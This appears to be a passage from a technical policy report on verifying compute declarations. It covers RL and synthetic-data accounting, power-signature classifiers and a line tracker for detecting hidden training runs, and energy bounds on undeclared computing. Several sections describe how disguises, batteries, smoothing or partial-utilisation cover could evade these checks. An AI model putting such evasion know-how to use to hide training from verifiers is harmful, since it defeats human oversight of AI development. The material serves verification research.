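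The share of training time spent writing answers depends heavily on their length. When answers could run to 16,000 tokens, *History Rhymes* (2025) found a share of 84% for a coding model and 91% for a maths model, though *SortedRL* (2026) reports 70% for the same length. Above 32,000 tokens, *History Rhymes* found more than 95%. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes the training of two Cantonese-language models, shows the same effect within one project. The larger model spent 87% of each round writing attempts in its long-answer stage. In an earlier stage that used less compute, it spent 23% on writing and 41% on updating.

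The share of training time spent generating text can overstate its share of FLOP. By the standard formulas in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a model needs about 2 operations per weight to generate a token and about 6 to train on it. If it trained once on every token it generated, generation would account for only a quarter of the FLOP. Generation takes so long partly because chips wait for data from memory, and partly because a few slow attempts hold up the rest. In one test in *EfficientRollout*, 90% of attempts finished within 16 seconds, but the last took 123.

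However, training systems discard much of what the model generates. If all 16 attempts at a problem get the same score, comparing them teaches the model nothing. The INTELLECT-2 system dropped such problems and kept generating until it had a full batch. It used about 4.5 times as many FLOP to generate text as to update the model, so generation took 82% of the total. Based on Erben and colleagues' figures, the ratio was even higher for AlphaGo Zero, an older program that learned Go by playing against itself. It used about 540 times as many FLOP to generate each move as to learn from it.

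A verifier who can see the requests can probably tell this work from a public chatbot. Gholipour and colleagues note that the training program has a whole batch of tasks from the start, tasks repeat in later rounds, and the weights keep changing. In training, the same client may also send every question 16 times, which is rare for a chatbot. Memory fingerprints like those Shavit proposed would show that the weights are changing.

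### Synthetic data and research agents

Synthetic data is text that one model writes to train another. It is harder to recognise than reinforcement learning because the writing model's weights never change. The training may also happen months later, at another site or another company. The same formulas give the cost of each part:

writing = 2 × weights of the writing model × tokens written

training = 6 × weights of the trained model × tokens kept

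Generating the training text takes a third as much compute as training on it if the two models are the same size and the developer keeps all the text. With a generating model ten times larger and only one token in ten kept, generation takes 33 times as much compute as training.

A large site can generate a whole training set quickly. At 0.34 Wh for a 400-token answer, a 100 MW site could generate about 2.8 trillion tokens a day. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, lists a language model trained on 36 trillion tokens. The site could generate that many in 13 days, or in a little over four months if the developer kept only a tenth of the output. It is unclear how much developers spend on generating training data, because Denain and Wu's figures don't separate it from experiments and unreleased models.

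An AI developer's own research agents also run models without changing their weights, while they write training code or analyse results. Published figures don't show how much power these agents use, so this is a rough estimate. If an agent finishes a 150 Wh task every ten minutes, it draws 900 watts continuously, and 100 MW supports about 110,000 agents. That is about 28 agents for each of 4,000 researchers, which is plausible at the largest developers but hardly anywhere else. Any training experiments that the agents start use additional power.

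### Writing in one place and updating in another

The chips that generate attempts can be far from the chips that update the weights. They send attempts and scores to the updating chips and receive new weights in return. The attempts take up little space, about 160 megabytes for 4,096 of them at 10,000 tokens each. The weights are much larger, but a short delay in sending them does little harm. In tests on a small model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that training worked just as well when the attempts came from a version of the model up to four steps old.

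INTELLECT-2 relied on this to use machines that members of the public contributed from around the world. A central cluster updated the weights and sent out a 62-gigabyte copy, which took 14 minutes on average. After another 22 to 29 minutes, the cluster had enough checked attempts for the next round. The team ran its experiments over two weeks.

The coding company Cursor used a similar arrangement commercially. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the writing half for its trillion-weight model ran in clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster. Fireworks AI, a company that serves models for other businesses, ran those clusters. Each update changed the weights only slightly, so Cursor sent just the differences, a few gigabytes, through ordinary cloud storage. The whole job used GPUs in three regions. The report gives no chip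 count, but in a talk published by AI Engineer, a Cursor speaker described training a Composer model on thousands of GPUs, which would draw at least a few megawatts.

Fireworks could truthfully have declared that those clusters were serving a model to a paying customer, even though they were also doing part of a training run. Other companies may sell the same service. *NeMo-DCR* (2026) cites a post by Baseten, another serving company, about managed generation for reinforcement learning. If writing attempts takes 4.5 times as much computing as updating the model, a 100 MW site that only writes attempts could supply an updating cluster of roughly 22 MW elsewhere.

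Reinforcement learning complicates the proposal by Scher and Thiergart to give groups of 128 chips an outside connection only fast enough for text. Such a connection would still block ordinary training, but in reinforcement learning the model's attempts at tasks are text, so only the incoming weights would be slow to transfer. At 0.34 Wh per answer, 128 H100s write about 0.23 megabytes of text a second. A connection of that speed would need about six hours to bring in five gigabytes of weight changes. The limit would slow reinforcement learning a great deal without ruling it out, and the verifier would also need a record of every time the operator loads new weights.

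INTELLECT-2 describes a way to check such records. Strangers owned the machines, so the team had to confirm that each one had used the right weights. Every machine stored a compact trace of the model's internal results, which slowed it by about 1%, and a trusted computer could check the trace up to 100 times faster than the machine had written the text. A verifier with access to the weights could use the same method to find out which version of a model produced a sample of answers.

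### Training on real users' requests

Cursor also trains its coding agent on customers' sessions with it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company collects billions of tokens from these sessions, turns users' reactions into scores, updates the model's weights and releases the new version. Each cycle takes about five hours. In a trial, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

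An operator like this would pass every test for a serving business, because real users pay for its answers. But each request is also a practice attempt for the model, so no verifier could sort the requests into serving and training. The loads may still be modest. At 1,950 Wh per million tokens, five billion tokens over five hours would draw about 2 MW.

### Fine-tuning for customers

Many rental and serving companies also sell fine-tuning, in which a customer trains an existing model a little further on its own data. A site whose operator is honest about its business may therefore show signs of both serving and training.

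Most such jobs should be tiny compared with a frontier run. The two Cantonese models took about 2,800 GPU-hours, including failed attempts, and nearly nine tenths of that went to reinforcement learning. On H100s that would be 3.9 MWh, which a 100 MW site uses in under two and a half minutes. An operator would need about 60 projects of that size every day to keep 10 MW in use. Even for Meta's Llama 3, which has 405 billion weights, Erben and colleagues guess that fine-tuning on example answers took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the main training run. A 100 MW site of H100s could do that in three and a half hours.

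Some customers want much larger training jobs. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes Fireworks as the supplier of infrastructure for Cursor's reinforcement learning, a far bigger job than adapting a model to a company's documents. An operator that explains signs of training by pointing to its fine-tuning service should therefore list the size of each job, because such a service would explain a thousand small jobs for different customers but not a single job that occupies thousands of chips for months.

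### What a declaration should count

One way to handle these overlaps is to count all the computing that contributes to a model, wherever it happens, as the European Commission does for the EU's AI Act. Developers must include the computing used to generate synthetic data unless the data is public. If they generate 100 samples and train on the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. They can leave out evaluations, as well as research that helps only through what humans learn from it. That wording leaves unclear whether research counts when AI agents learn the lessons and apply them without a human. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out in practice what the Act requires for models that a company uses only internally.

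*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission, asked the Commission to drop the duty to track synthetic data. It argued that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset and can't isolate the computing behind the part they use. The first argument is weak because the Commission wants developers to count the discarded text too. The second is stronger for old data that nobody kept records of. For new data, developers can roughly estimate the computing from just the size of the model that wrote it and the number of tokens, and the Commission accepts errors of up to 30%.

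The other option is to count only weight updates and accept that some relevant computation will be missed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, leaves out methods that don't change a model's weights. It partly compensates with a separate, lower limit on post-training, meaning any training after the main run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and lists a numerical post-training limit only for this one. The limit is 10^23 FLOP, compared with 10^24 for training as a whole.

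Erben and colleagues take a middle position and would count as training both weight updates and any generation that depends on the model's current state. That includes the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, but not synthetic data that other developers could reuse. They concede that the AI Act lists synthetic data among the things to count. California's limit of 10^26 FLOP also covers reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

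The choice can decide whether a model exceeds a limit. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 FLOP on the main run, 10^25 on updates in reinforcement learning, 4.5 × 10^25 on writing the attempts and 2 × 10^25 on private synthetic data:

| What counts | Total FLOP | What operators would declare | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates only | 7 × 10^25 | Every training job, with its chips, dates and FLOP | Attempts, synthetic data, agents |
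| Updates and generation that depends on the current model | 1.15 × 10^26 | Also every site that writes attempts, its token counts and each delivery of new weights | Reusable synthetic data, most agents' work |
| All contributing computing | 1.35 × 10^26 | Also all text written for private training data, including discarded text, and the model that wrote it | Public synthetic data, lessons that humans learn |

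With a limit of 10^26, the developer would be under it on the narrow definition and over it on the other two.

Broader declarations are also harder to check. One safeguard against false training records is requiring the data to be in random order, but Baker and colleagues note that this doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates the data during training.

Under the narrow definition, a site that only runs models has to declare almost nothing. It could generate attempts for another company's training run all year and truthfully declare no training. Under the broadest definition, the operator would have to declare something it may not know. Fireworks could tell that it was helping to train a model because Cursor kept sending it new weights. But a company that sells text in bulk knows only that a customer buys a lot of it, so the developer who trains on synthetic data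 has to declare it. The serving company can still declare how many tokens each large customer bought, and the verifier can compare the two declarations.

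## Whether power readings can tell training from other work

A power meter can at best detect the part of training that updates a model's weights. A site that only generates practice attempts or synthetic data should draw power much like a site serving a chatbot. But some group of chips has to update the weights, and this changes their power draw in a recognisable way. Four studies in 2026 mostly succeeded in recognising it, but three measured single servers and the fourth used a simulation, so it is still unclear how well their methods would work on a whole site.

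### Training on one chip

Each step of training has a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update, while serving needs only the forward pass. In the forward pass, the chip runs text through the model, and during training it also compares the model's predictions with the real text. In the backward pass, it works out how to correct each weight, and in the weight update it applies the corrections.

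The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as much energy as reading it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that no operator can avoid using this extra energy. But a power meter doesn't count tokens, and a chip that reads three times as many tokens for users may use as much energy as one that is training. The verifier therefore needs a trustworthy token count to tell the two apart this way.

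The dip in power during the weight update is more useful. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the phases of training differ most clearly in fluctuations slower than 200 cycles a second. A probe on the chip's power cable can record these, but the fastest of them never reach the site's meter. Cheerla (2026) explains in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* that a server's power supply holds its input current for one or two cycles of the mains, so a whole site needs roughly 50 milliseconds to change its draw.

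Training steps barely show in the power readings of a chip that works alone, because it never has to wait for other chips. Kimpson and colleagues measured an A100 that drew about 370 watts while training, and each step changed this by only a few watts.

### Thousands of chips in step

The cadence is much stronger in a large run. Kimpson and colleagues based their simulation on published measurements in which computing fills 55–80% of each cycle and power falls by about 30% for the rest. In a hall that draws 78 MW while its chips compute, a 30% fall is a swing of about 23 MW. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for training racks, gives a fall of 80% within milliseconds for the H100 chip itself. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large H100 jobs in which power swung by tens of megawatts per data centre.

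The cadence is visible from outside because the chips' swings add up. Suppose that each of 10,000 chips rises and falls by 200 watts:

all in step: 10,000 × 200 W = 2 MW

each at its own time: √10,000 × 200 W = 20 kW

Synchronised power swings add up in proportion to the number of chips, while unsynchronised swings mostly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of that number. The contrast between training and other work should therefore be greater at a large site than in a laboratory.

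In the large H100 training jobs cited in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, power swings repeated at intervals ranging from one second to a few tens of seconds. A detector that checks only for the faster swings could miss some ordinary training.

### Serving and rendering

A large chatbot service has no shared power cycle because at any moment it is processing some users' prompts, which draws more power, and generating answers for others. Ricardo Bianchini of Microsoft said at a November 2024 workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), that training causes power swings large enough to destabilise the grid, whereas serving draws much less power because it responds to users and leaves chips less busy. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites supporting measurements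 from cloud data centres, where training clusters had only about 3% of their power limit to spare at their synchronised peaks, while serving clusters had about 21%.

Render farms should have no shared cycle either, because the machines finish their frames at different times. This is an inference from how rendering works, as none of the four studies measured a render farm.

### Laboratory tests

| Study | Readings | Hardware | Honest work in the test |
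|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, June | Nine built-in counters, once a second | Nine GPU models, up to eight chips at a time | Serving, rendering and video, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, September | Current probe, 10 million times a second | One H200 | Prompt reading, 25 non-AI tasks |
| Kimpson and colleagues, October | Site meter, 20 times a second | None (simulation) | Serving |
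| Kimpson, November | Current probe, 200,000 times a second | One H200 | Serving, idling |

Rahman and Tajdari collected the widest range of work. Of their 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were serving and 185 were something else. The counters recorded power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, sorted 30-second samples into training and other work. It was right 98.2% of the time, recognising 98.9% of the training samples and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the rest as training.

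A version that learned from eight of the GPU models was right more than 99% of the time on the ninth, so a verifier might not have to start again whenever a new chip comes out. But versions that learned from a single consumer card often fell below 50% on data-centre chips, so the examples need to be varied.

Only 36 of the runs, less than 3% of the total, were rendering or video processing, so the overall accuracy is weak evidence about render farms. The method also depends on counters that the operator's software could falsify. Rahman and Tajdari accept this and say the chip would need tamper-resistant sensors and a way to sign its readings.

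Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids that problem. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models, each while serving and during three kinds of training, and of 25 other tasks. The models had 4 to 21 billion weights. Their classifier was 97% accurate on models it had not been trained on. It was still about 95% accurate when they kept only 38,000 readings a second, and that lower rate would make the equipment cheaper.

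The 97% figure comes from tests that only partly represent the three businesses. In the serving recordings, the chip processed prompts but generated no answers, which is closer to an agent with a very long input than to an ordinary chatbot. The 25 other tasks were mostly basic operations such as sorting numbers and copying memory, and none was rendering.

A later test raised more serious doubts about such classifiers. Kimpson ran two detectors published by Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings from another H200 setup. One flagged all of the honest prompt reading as training, even though its examples of serving were all prompt reading. The other flagged only 2.4% of the honest prompt reading but missed all of one kind of hidden training. A detector that is highly accurate in one laboratory may therefore not stay so when the model and equipment change.

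Kimpson's own method compares the current with recordings of the declared work, and needs no examples of training. Earlier studies had tested short, separate samples, but Kimpson also ran the detector as a continuous monitor. It found all 188 bursts of training hidden among serving, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The typical delay was three seconds. (In 47 cases an earlier alarm was still on when the burst began.)

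The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work, but the chip was busy for only 29 minutes of that time. For serving alone, the data are consistent with as many as six false alarms an hour. Kimpson also used only one model, with 168 million weights, while a real service may run dozens of much larger ones.

A monitor based on recordings made within a few minutes on one day flagged 29% of the same work on other days, so the verifier should record over several days. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all of it. The verifier would notice that mistake, but might not notice if training got into the recordings, because the monitor could then treat training as normal without raising alarms on honest work. An inspector therefore has to watch the recordings being made, and should later run some known training to check that the monitor still flags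 it.

All four studies also tested disguised training:

- Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right 95% of the time on average about disguises it had not seen. The rate fell to 43–87% when the people designing the disguise had studied an earlier version of the classifier.
- Gargiulo and Kulp detected at least 99% of most disguised training and 48–88% of the hardest kind. An extra test for the dip during weight updates raised the second figure to at least 98%. The disguises cost 28–69% of training speed.
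- Kimpson and colleagues' simulated site meter missed the strongest disguise in up to 73% of five-minute samples, but caught most such runs within a day.
- Kimpson's detection rate of at least 99.9% may not hold against an operator who adapts to the detector, which the study didn't test.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

To identify training from a site's power readings, an analyst has to find one rhythm in the combined load of thousands of machines. A steady rhythm would be easy to find, but an overheating chip or a congested link can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59% of runs whose frequency varied by about 0.1 cycles a second.

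They therefore adapted a line tracker, a method that navies developed for following the sound of a moving vessel and that physicists use to search for gravitational waves. It works in four steps:

1. Divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
3. Compare each frequency with the median for its frame.
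4. Find the path from frame to frame that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around.

The third step gives every frequency k in every frame j a contrast, L:

L(k, j) = ln(strength of frequency k in frame j ÷ median strength in frame j)

The score V belongs to the best path:

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ × Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

Here N is the number of frames and kⱼ is the position of the path in frame j, counted in steps of 0.0625 cycles a second. The second sum is the total distance the path moves. Since λ is 1, each step of movement carries a penalty of one unit of contrast.

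A cadence 7.4 times as strong as the median has a contrast of ln 7.4, or 2.0. If it moves by one step in every fourth frame, the penalty averages 0.25 per frame and the score is about 1.75. A perfectly steady rhythm would reach the study's alarm threshold of about 0.91 at only 2.5 times the median. The threshold has to be above zero because random noise also contains a best path. One simulated serving load with no rhythm scored 0.73.

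There are about 10^49 possible paths, far too many to check one by one. But the best path to any point always extends the best path to some point in the previous frame by one step. The program therefore keeps only the best path to each of the 23 frequencies in each frame. This needs fewer than 20,000 comparisons, which take a computer almost no time.

In the simulation, one large job took 90% of the site's peak AI load, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The tracker's task was to classify the large job as training or serving. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected every training run whose cadence wandered moderately and 96% of those whose cadence wandered most.

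The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second had much the same effect, because a one-second average of a one-second cycle includes both the high part and the low part. Many grid companies have instruments called synchrophasors, which are more than fast enough. Cheerla notes that they usually report 30 or 60 times a second.

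The simulated training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to design the simulated serving themselves. They deliberately made it noisy, as if the whole service ran as a single unit. A real site has many independent units whose fluctuations partly cancel, so this made the test harder than reality. But the test may also have been too easy, because real serving could have regular patterns that the simulation left out. The search covers only cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so detecting slower runs would need a wider search with longer frames. Finding a cadence also doesn't show how large the run is, and energy totals limit its possible size only loosely.

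### Readings from real sites

Hardly any measurements from whole sites are public. Cheerla reviewed 160 documents on data centres as electrical loads and found 19 pieces of field evidence, most of them about how sites react to grid faults. The most relevant is about a year of synchrophasor measurements by the Virginia utility Dominion, which showed a steady oscillation about every 2.5 seconds (0.40 Hz). Engineers first thought it was a grid stability problem, but later found that changing data centre workloads were causing it.

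This is good evidence that a computing rhythm can pass through a site's power equipment and reach the grid. The rhythm also falls within the tracker's range. But this doesn't show that the tracker would have been right, which would require comparing the rhythm with the operator's record of what the chips were doing.

Dominion also recorded an oscillation of 14.7 cycles a second that lasted about two hours. The site's owner confirmed that it came from the backup-power units that protect servers from interruptions, not from computing.

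A slow meter could make such an oscillation look like training. If it took an instantaneous reading twice a second, it would record 14.7 cycles a second as 0.7, well within the tracker's range. Wheels in films seem to turn slowly backwards for the same reason. Averaging each reading over half a second would remove most of the false rhythm. At 20 readings a second, the oscillation would appear at 5.3 cycles a second, outside the range. Two readings a second should therefore be the bare minimum.

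Other data are less useful. Vercellino and colleagues mention a power trace that large cloud companies published from a site training a language model, but it covers only a few minutes and the companies removed the scale in megawatts. Vercellino and colleagues measured the power use of H100 servers ten times a second, but used a computer model to estimate the load of a whole site. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that grid researchers have often assumed a simple on-off pattern because they lacked real data.

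A fairly simple experiment is still missing, in which a company lets researchers meter one building's power for a few weeks and gives them an accurate log of the jobs run there. The researchers could then count how often each method identified the type of work correctly, including chatbot serving and film rendering.

### Honest loads with a rhythm

Work other than training can also make power draw rise and fall regularly. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't train a model, including requests that arrive in regular waves, an unrelated program with a repeating cycle, and a power controller that keeps overcorrecting. They tried three classifiers that used more information than the tracker's score, and each one flagged every load as training at least 97% of the time. Better analysis can't solve this, because any method must give the same answer for two loads that produce the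 same readings.

| Honest load | Why it may have a rhythm | What the verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| Servers that only read prompts | Under heavy demand they process one full batch after another | Whether the rhythm weakens when users are asleep |
| Bulk offline serving | Many chips process large batches together, for instance to evaluate a model | Whether it starts and stops with a job in the customer's order |
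| Power-control loops | The chip or site keeps adjusting its own power | Whether it also appears during work the verifier has supervised |
| Backup-power equipment | A fault makes the equipment oscillate | Whether it continues when the computing load changes |
| Permitted fine-tuning | It is real training, on a small scale | Whether the declared jobs match its timing and size |

Prompt reading probably matters most when assessing a claim that a power load comes from chatbot serving. Large services often read prompts and generate answers on separate groups of servers, because the two tasks use chips differently. The servers that read prompts then only run forward passes and transfer the results. Coding agents make such groups more common because they read far more text than they write.

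Kimpson and colleagues found that their A100's own power-control loop produced a rhythm of 0.31–0.45 cycles a second whenever the chip's load varied. That range includes the 0.40 cycles a second that Dominion recorded. But the loops on separate chips should run independently, so their rhythms would mostly cancel out at a large site. The rhythm from a single loop controlling a whole building wouldn't cancel out this way.

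Gravitational-wave researchers keep a list of the rhythms that their own instruments produce, and discard any signal that matches. A verifier could keep a similar list for each site. When a signal matches, the verifier should check further rather than discard it, because a training run might have the same rhythm.

An alarm also means something different for each business. At a render farm, a site-wide rhythm would be hard to explain. At a serving site, it could come from prompt reading or bulk work, and at a rental site, it may simply mean that a tenant is training a model.

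### Batteries and smoothing

Grid companies want operators to remove the power swings that a verifier looks for. According to Cheerla, the American utility Southern Company limits a site's swings to 10 MW at frequencies from 0.1 to 5 Hz and to 2.5 MW from 5 to 55 Hz. A site with a 23 MW training swing would have to cut it by more than half. *EasyRider* reports that some planned data centres have failed to get approval because of the instability that training can cause.

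Training may still be detectable under such a limit, because a 10 MW swing is still large and the tracker compares each frequency with others in the same reading. If smoothing weakens them all by about the same amount, the score should hardly change until the rhythm is too weak to distinguish from noise from the meter or the cooling system.

Stronger smoothing could achieve that. *EasyRider* proposes energy storage in each rack that spreads millisecond changes over thirty seconds or more. A simple 30-second average would remove about 99% of a power swing that repeats every second. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026) proposes combining batteries with supercapacitors, which handle the fastest changes. Operators can also use software to even out the load, though *From Grid to Chip* (2026) describes this as only a supplement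 to other measures.

An honest operator therefore has good reasons to install equipment that can hide a training cadence, so batteries at a site aren't evidence of concealment. A smooth load at the grid connection is also not evidence against training. Kimpson and colleagues didn't simulate storage large enough to flatten the load completely, so their detection rates don't apply to a site with that much storage.

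One suggestion is to move the meter to the chips' side of the storage, where the load still rises and falls with the training. Metering the storage also works, because it has to charge and discharge in time with the training. For a battery hall, this needs only one or two more meters. If the storage is inside the racks, the verifier needs meters on all the racks, or at least on a random sample. A verifier should therefore ask for a diagram of the power system before deciding where to put its meters.

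### How often an alarm is right

A detector that makes few mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms if few sites hide training. Rahman and Tajdari's figures can illustrate this, although they apply to 30-second samples from servers and not to whole sites. Suppose that a verifier checks 10,000 sites once each, and 1% of them are hiding training:

hidden training flagged: 100 × 0.989 ≈ 99 sites

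honest sites flagged: 9,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 303 sites

chance that a flag is right: 99 ÷ (99 + 303) ≈ 25%

Three out of four flagged sites would not be hiding training. But the check would still be useful, because the verifier could concentrate on about 400 sites instead of 10,000. Only about one in 8,700 unflagged sites would be hiding training.

A second reading helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first reading's. Hidden training is about 32 times as likely as honest work to cause a flag (98.9 ÷ 3.06), so each independent flag multiplies the odds of hidden training by about 32. Two flags raise those odds from 1 to 99 to about 10.6 to 1, a probability of 91%.

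| Share of sites hiding training | One flag is right | Two flags in a row | Three flags in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 51% | 97% |
| 1% | 25% | 91% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 78% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The verifier can't simply keep measuring until something sets off the alarm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a meter that judges every five minutes would wrongly flag each honest site about three times a day. Kimpson and colleagues avoid this by adding up the evidence. They compare each five-minute score with 5,000 scores from simulated honest sites, and calculate p, roughly the share of honest scores that are at least as high. Each sample then contributes a factor:

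factor = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

The alarm goes off when the product of all the factors passes 1,000. A sample that scores higher than all 5,000 honest ones has a factor of 35, so two in a row are enough (35 × 35 = 1,225). An average honest sample has a p of 0.5 and a factor of 0.7, which lowers the product. In the simulation, this rule wrongly flagged 3 of 2,000 honest sites in a day.

Longer monitoring helps most with disguised training, where single samples are unreliable. The rule caught 44% of the most strongly disguised runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. If 100 of 10,000 sites hid training this well, a day of monitoring would flag 87 of them along with about 15 honest sites, so about 85% of flags would be correct.

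These calculations assume that false alarms at an honest site are random and independent from one reading to the next. Many of the honest loads described above would instead cause a false alarm at every reading. Suppose that 1% of honest sites run bulk serving jobs with a strong rhythm all day. Among 10,000 sites, 99 honest ones would then be flagged every time, along with at most 100 that hide training. About half of the flags would be wrong even after a year of monitoring.

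More readings from the same meter can't separate those two groups, so the verifier needs a method with different weaknesses. It could put current probes on a random sample of chips and look for weight updates, which don't happen in bulk serving. It could also re-run some of the declared work on a trusted computer to see whether the same rhythm appears.

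## How much training could run beside a real business

The hardest site to check is one whose declared business is real but uses only some of the chips. Suppose a 100 MW site has 71,000 H100s. It serves a popular chatbot on 60% of them, and every answer in the chatbot's log is genuine, but it secretly trains a model on the other 40%, or 28,400 chips. In nine months at 40% utilisation, those chips could do 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than half of what it took to train Grok 4.

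Customers can confirm how much computing the site did for them, which gives the verifier a minimum for the site's total. To rule out a hidden training run, the verifier needs a maximum for the rest of the site's computing, which customers can't provide.

### What an energy total leaves open

It is tempting to get this maximum by subtraction. The verifier would work out how much energy the declared business needs, subtract it from the meter reading and treat the rest as suspicious. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much undeclared computing could escape this test. Their calculation starts from the energy a chip uses over some period:

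E = r × D + q × H + E₀

- E is the total energy on the meter.
- D is the number of declared operations, and r is the average energy each one takes.
- H is the number of undeclared operations, and q is the average energy each one takes.
- E₀ is the overhead, the energy that the chip would use without computing anything.

The meter gives E. The operator declares D, and the calculation assumes that somebody has confirmed it. The verifier doesn't know r, q, H or E₀.

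The subtraction doesn't work because the energy per operation varies. A chip uses energy when its transistors switch, and the number that switch depends on the work. On an A100, an operation on 32-bit numbers took about 13.5 times as much energy as one on 8-bit numbers. Changing only the data nearly doubled the energy, while fetching the data from more distant memory added about 4%. Voltage also affects the energy, perhaps by a factor of 1.5, but Kimpson and colleagues took that figure from general physics because they couldn't control the voltage on their machines. Their measurements of r, the energy per operation, ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). If the verifier has confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range shrinks to 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

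An honest site could have used as much as r_max × D plus the highest plausible overhead, so only a reading above that level is suspicious. But the declared work may really have cost as little as r_min × D plus the lowest overhead. Undeclared work could have used all the energy in between:

H ≤ [(r_max − r_min) × D + ΔE₀] ÷ q_min

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest plausible values of r, ΔE₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest overhead, and q_min is the least energy an undeclared operation could take.

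To compare chips and periods of different sizes, let M be the number of operations the chip could do in the period at its peak speed, in the declared number format. The declared work then takes up a share h = D ÷ M of the chip's capacity. Dividing the limit on H by M gives:

energy limit = h × (r_max − r_min) ÷ q_min + ΔE₀ ÷ (q_min × M)

The undeclared work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. If the chip runs the undeclared work's number format γ times as fast as the declared one:

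time limit = (1 − h) × γ

The bound, β, is the smaller of the two limits. A β of 1 means the reading is consistent with as much hidden work as the chip could do in the whole period in the declared format. β can exceed 1 because an A100 runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so γ is 2.

The least energy-intensive operations that Kimpson and colleagues measured used 0.51 picojoules each, and the overhead varied by 41.2 watts. The A100's peak 16-bit rate is 312 trillion operations a second. With these values, the energy limit is 2.14 × h + 0.26 and the time limit is 2 × (1 − h).

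| Declared work, share of capacity (h) | Energy limit | Time limit | Bound (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A real business can therefore make hidden work harder to exclude. Each declared operation adds uncertainty about energy, so a site busy with genuine work has more unexplained energy than an idle one. The bound is highest, at 1.16, when the declared work uses 42% of capacity. Above 42%, the chip has too little free time for more hidden work.

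The figure of 1.16 is a deliberately pessimistic upper limit, because it sets r, q and E₀ to their worst values at once, which may not be possible on a real chip. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a real chip by comparing pairs of ten-second runs that did the same declared work and used nearly the same energy, although one run in each pair also did undeclared work. The energy test accepted undeclared operations of up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The runs were simple test calculations rather than training, but they show that the weakness is real. The true worst case for an energy meter on an A100 lies somewhere between 0.41 and 1.16.

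### What it takes to reach 0.059

Kimpson and colleagues then added conditions one at a time. Each row of the table keeps the conditions above it.

| Added condition | Bound (β) |
|---|---|
| The verifier has confirmed the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work, and can observe the original chip's clock speed and memory use | 0.34 |
| Undeclared operations take at least as much energy as those measured in a real language model | 0.071 |
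| The overhead is that of a chip at work, not a cold one | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work lets the verifier measure r instead of guessing it. But a chip's voltage changes with its clock speed, so the measurement applies to the original run only if the verifier knows the original chip's clock speed. Nobody can yet observe that speed reliably from outside the chip, and without it, re-running leaves the bound at about 1. An antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock speed, but Kimpson and colleagues leave that to future work.

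The bound of 0.34 also depends on r differing by only 0.05 picojoules between the operator's chips and the verifier's. That is reasonable for two A100s, since measurements on several A100s agreed to within 2–3%. If the verifier used another company's chips and the difference was 0.2 picojoules, the bound would be about 0.54.

The largest improvement after that comes from assuming that each hidden operation takes at least 2.53 picojoules, the lowest figure measured in part of a real language model. Operations that only multiplied zeros, which isn't useful work, took about a fifth as much, the least of any in the tests. The assumption is sensible if the worry is a hidden training run, but the measurements cover only two versions of one part of one model, and other useful work might take less energy.

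Here is what 0.059 would mean for a 1 GW site with 710,000 H100s over 90 days:

peak capacity: 710,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million ≈ 5.5 × 10^27 operations

not excluded: 0.059 × 5.5 × 10^27 ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

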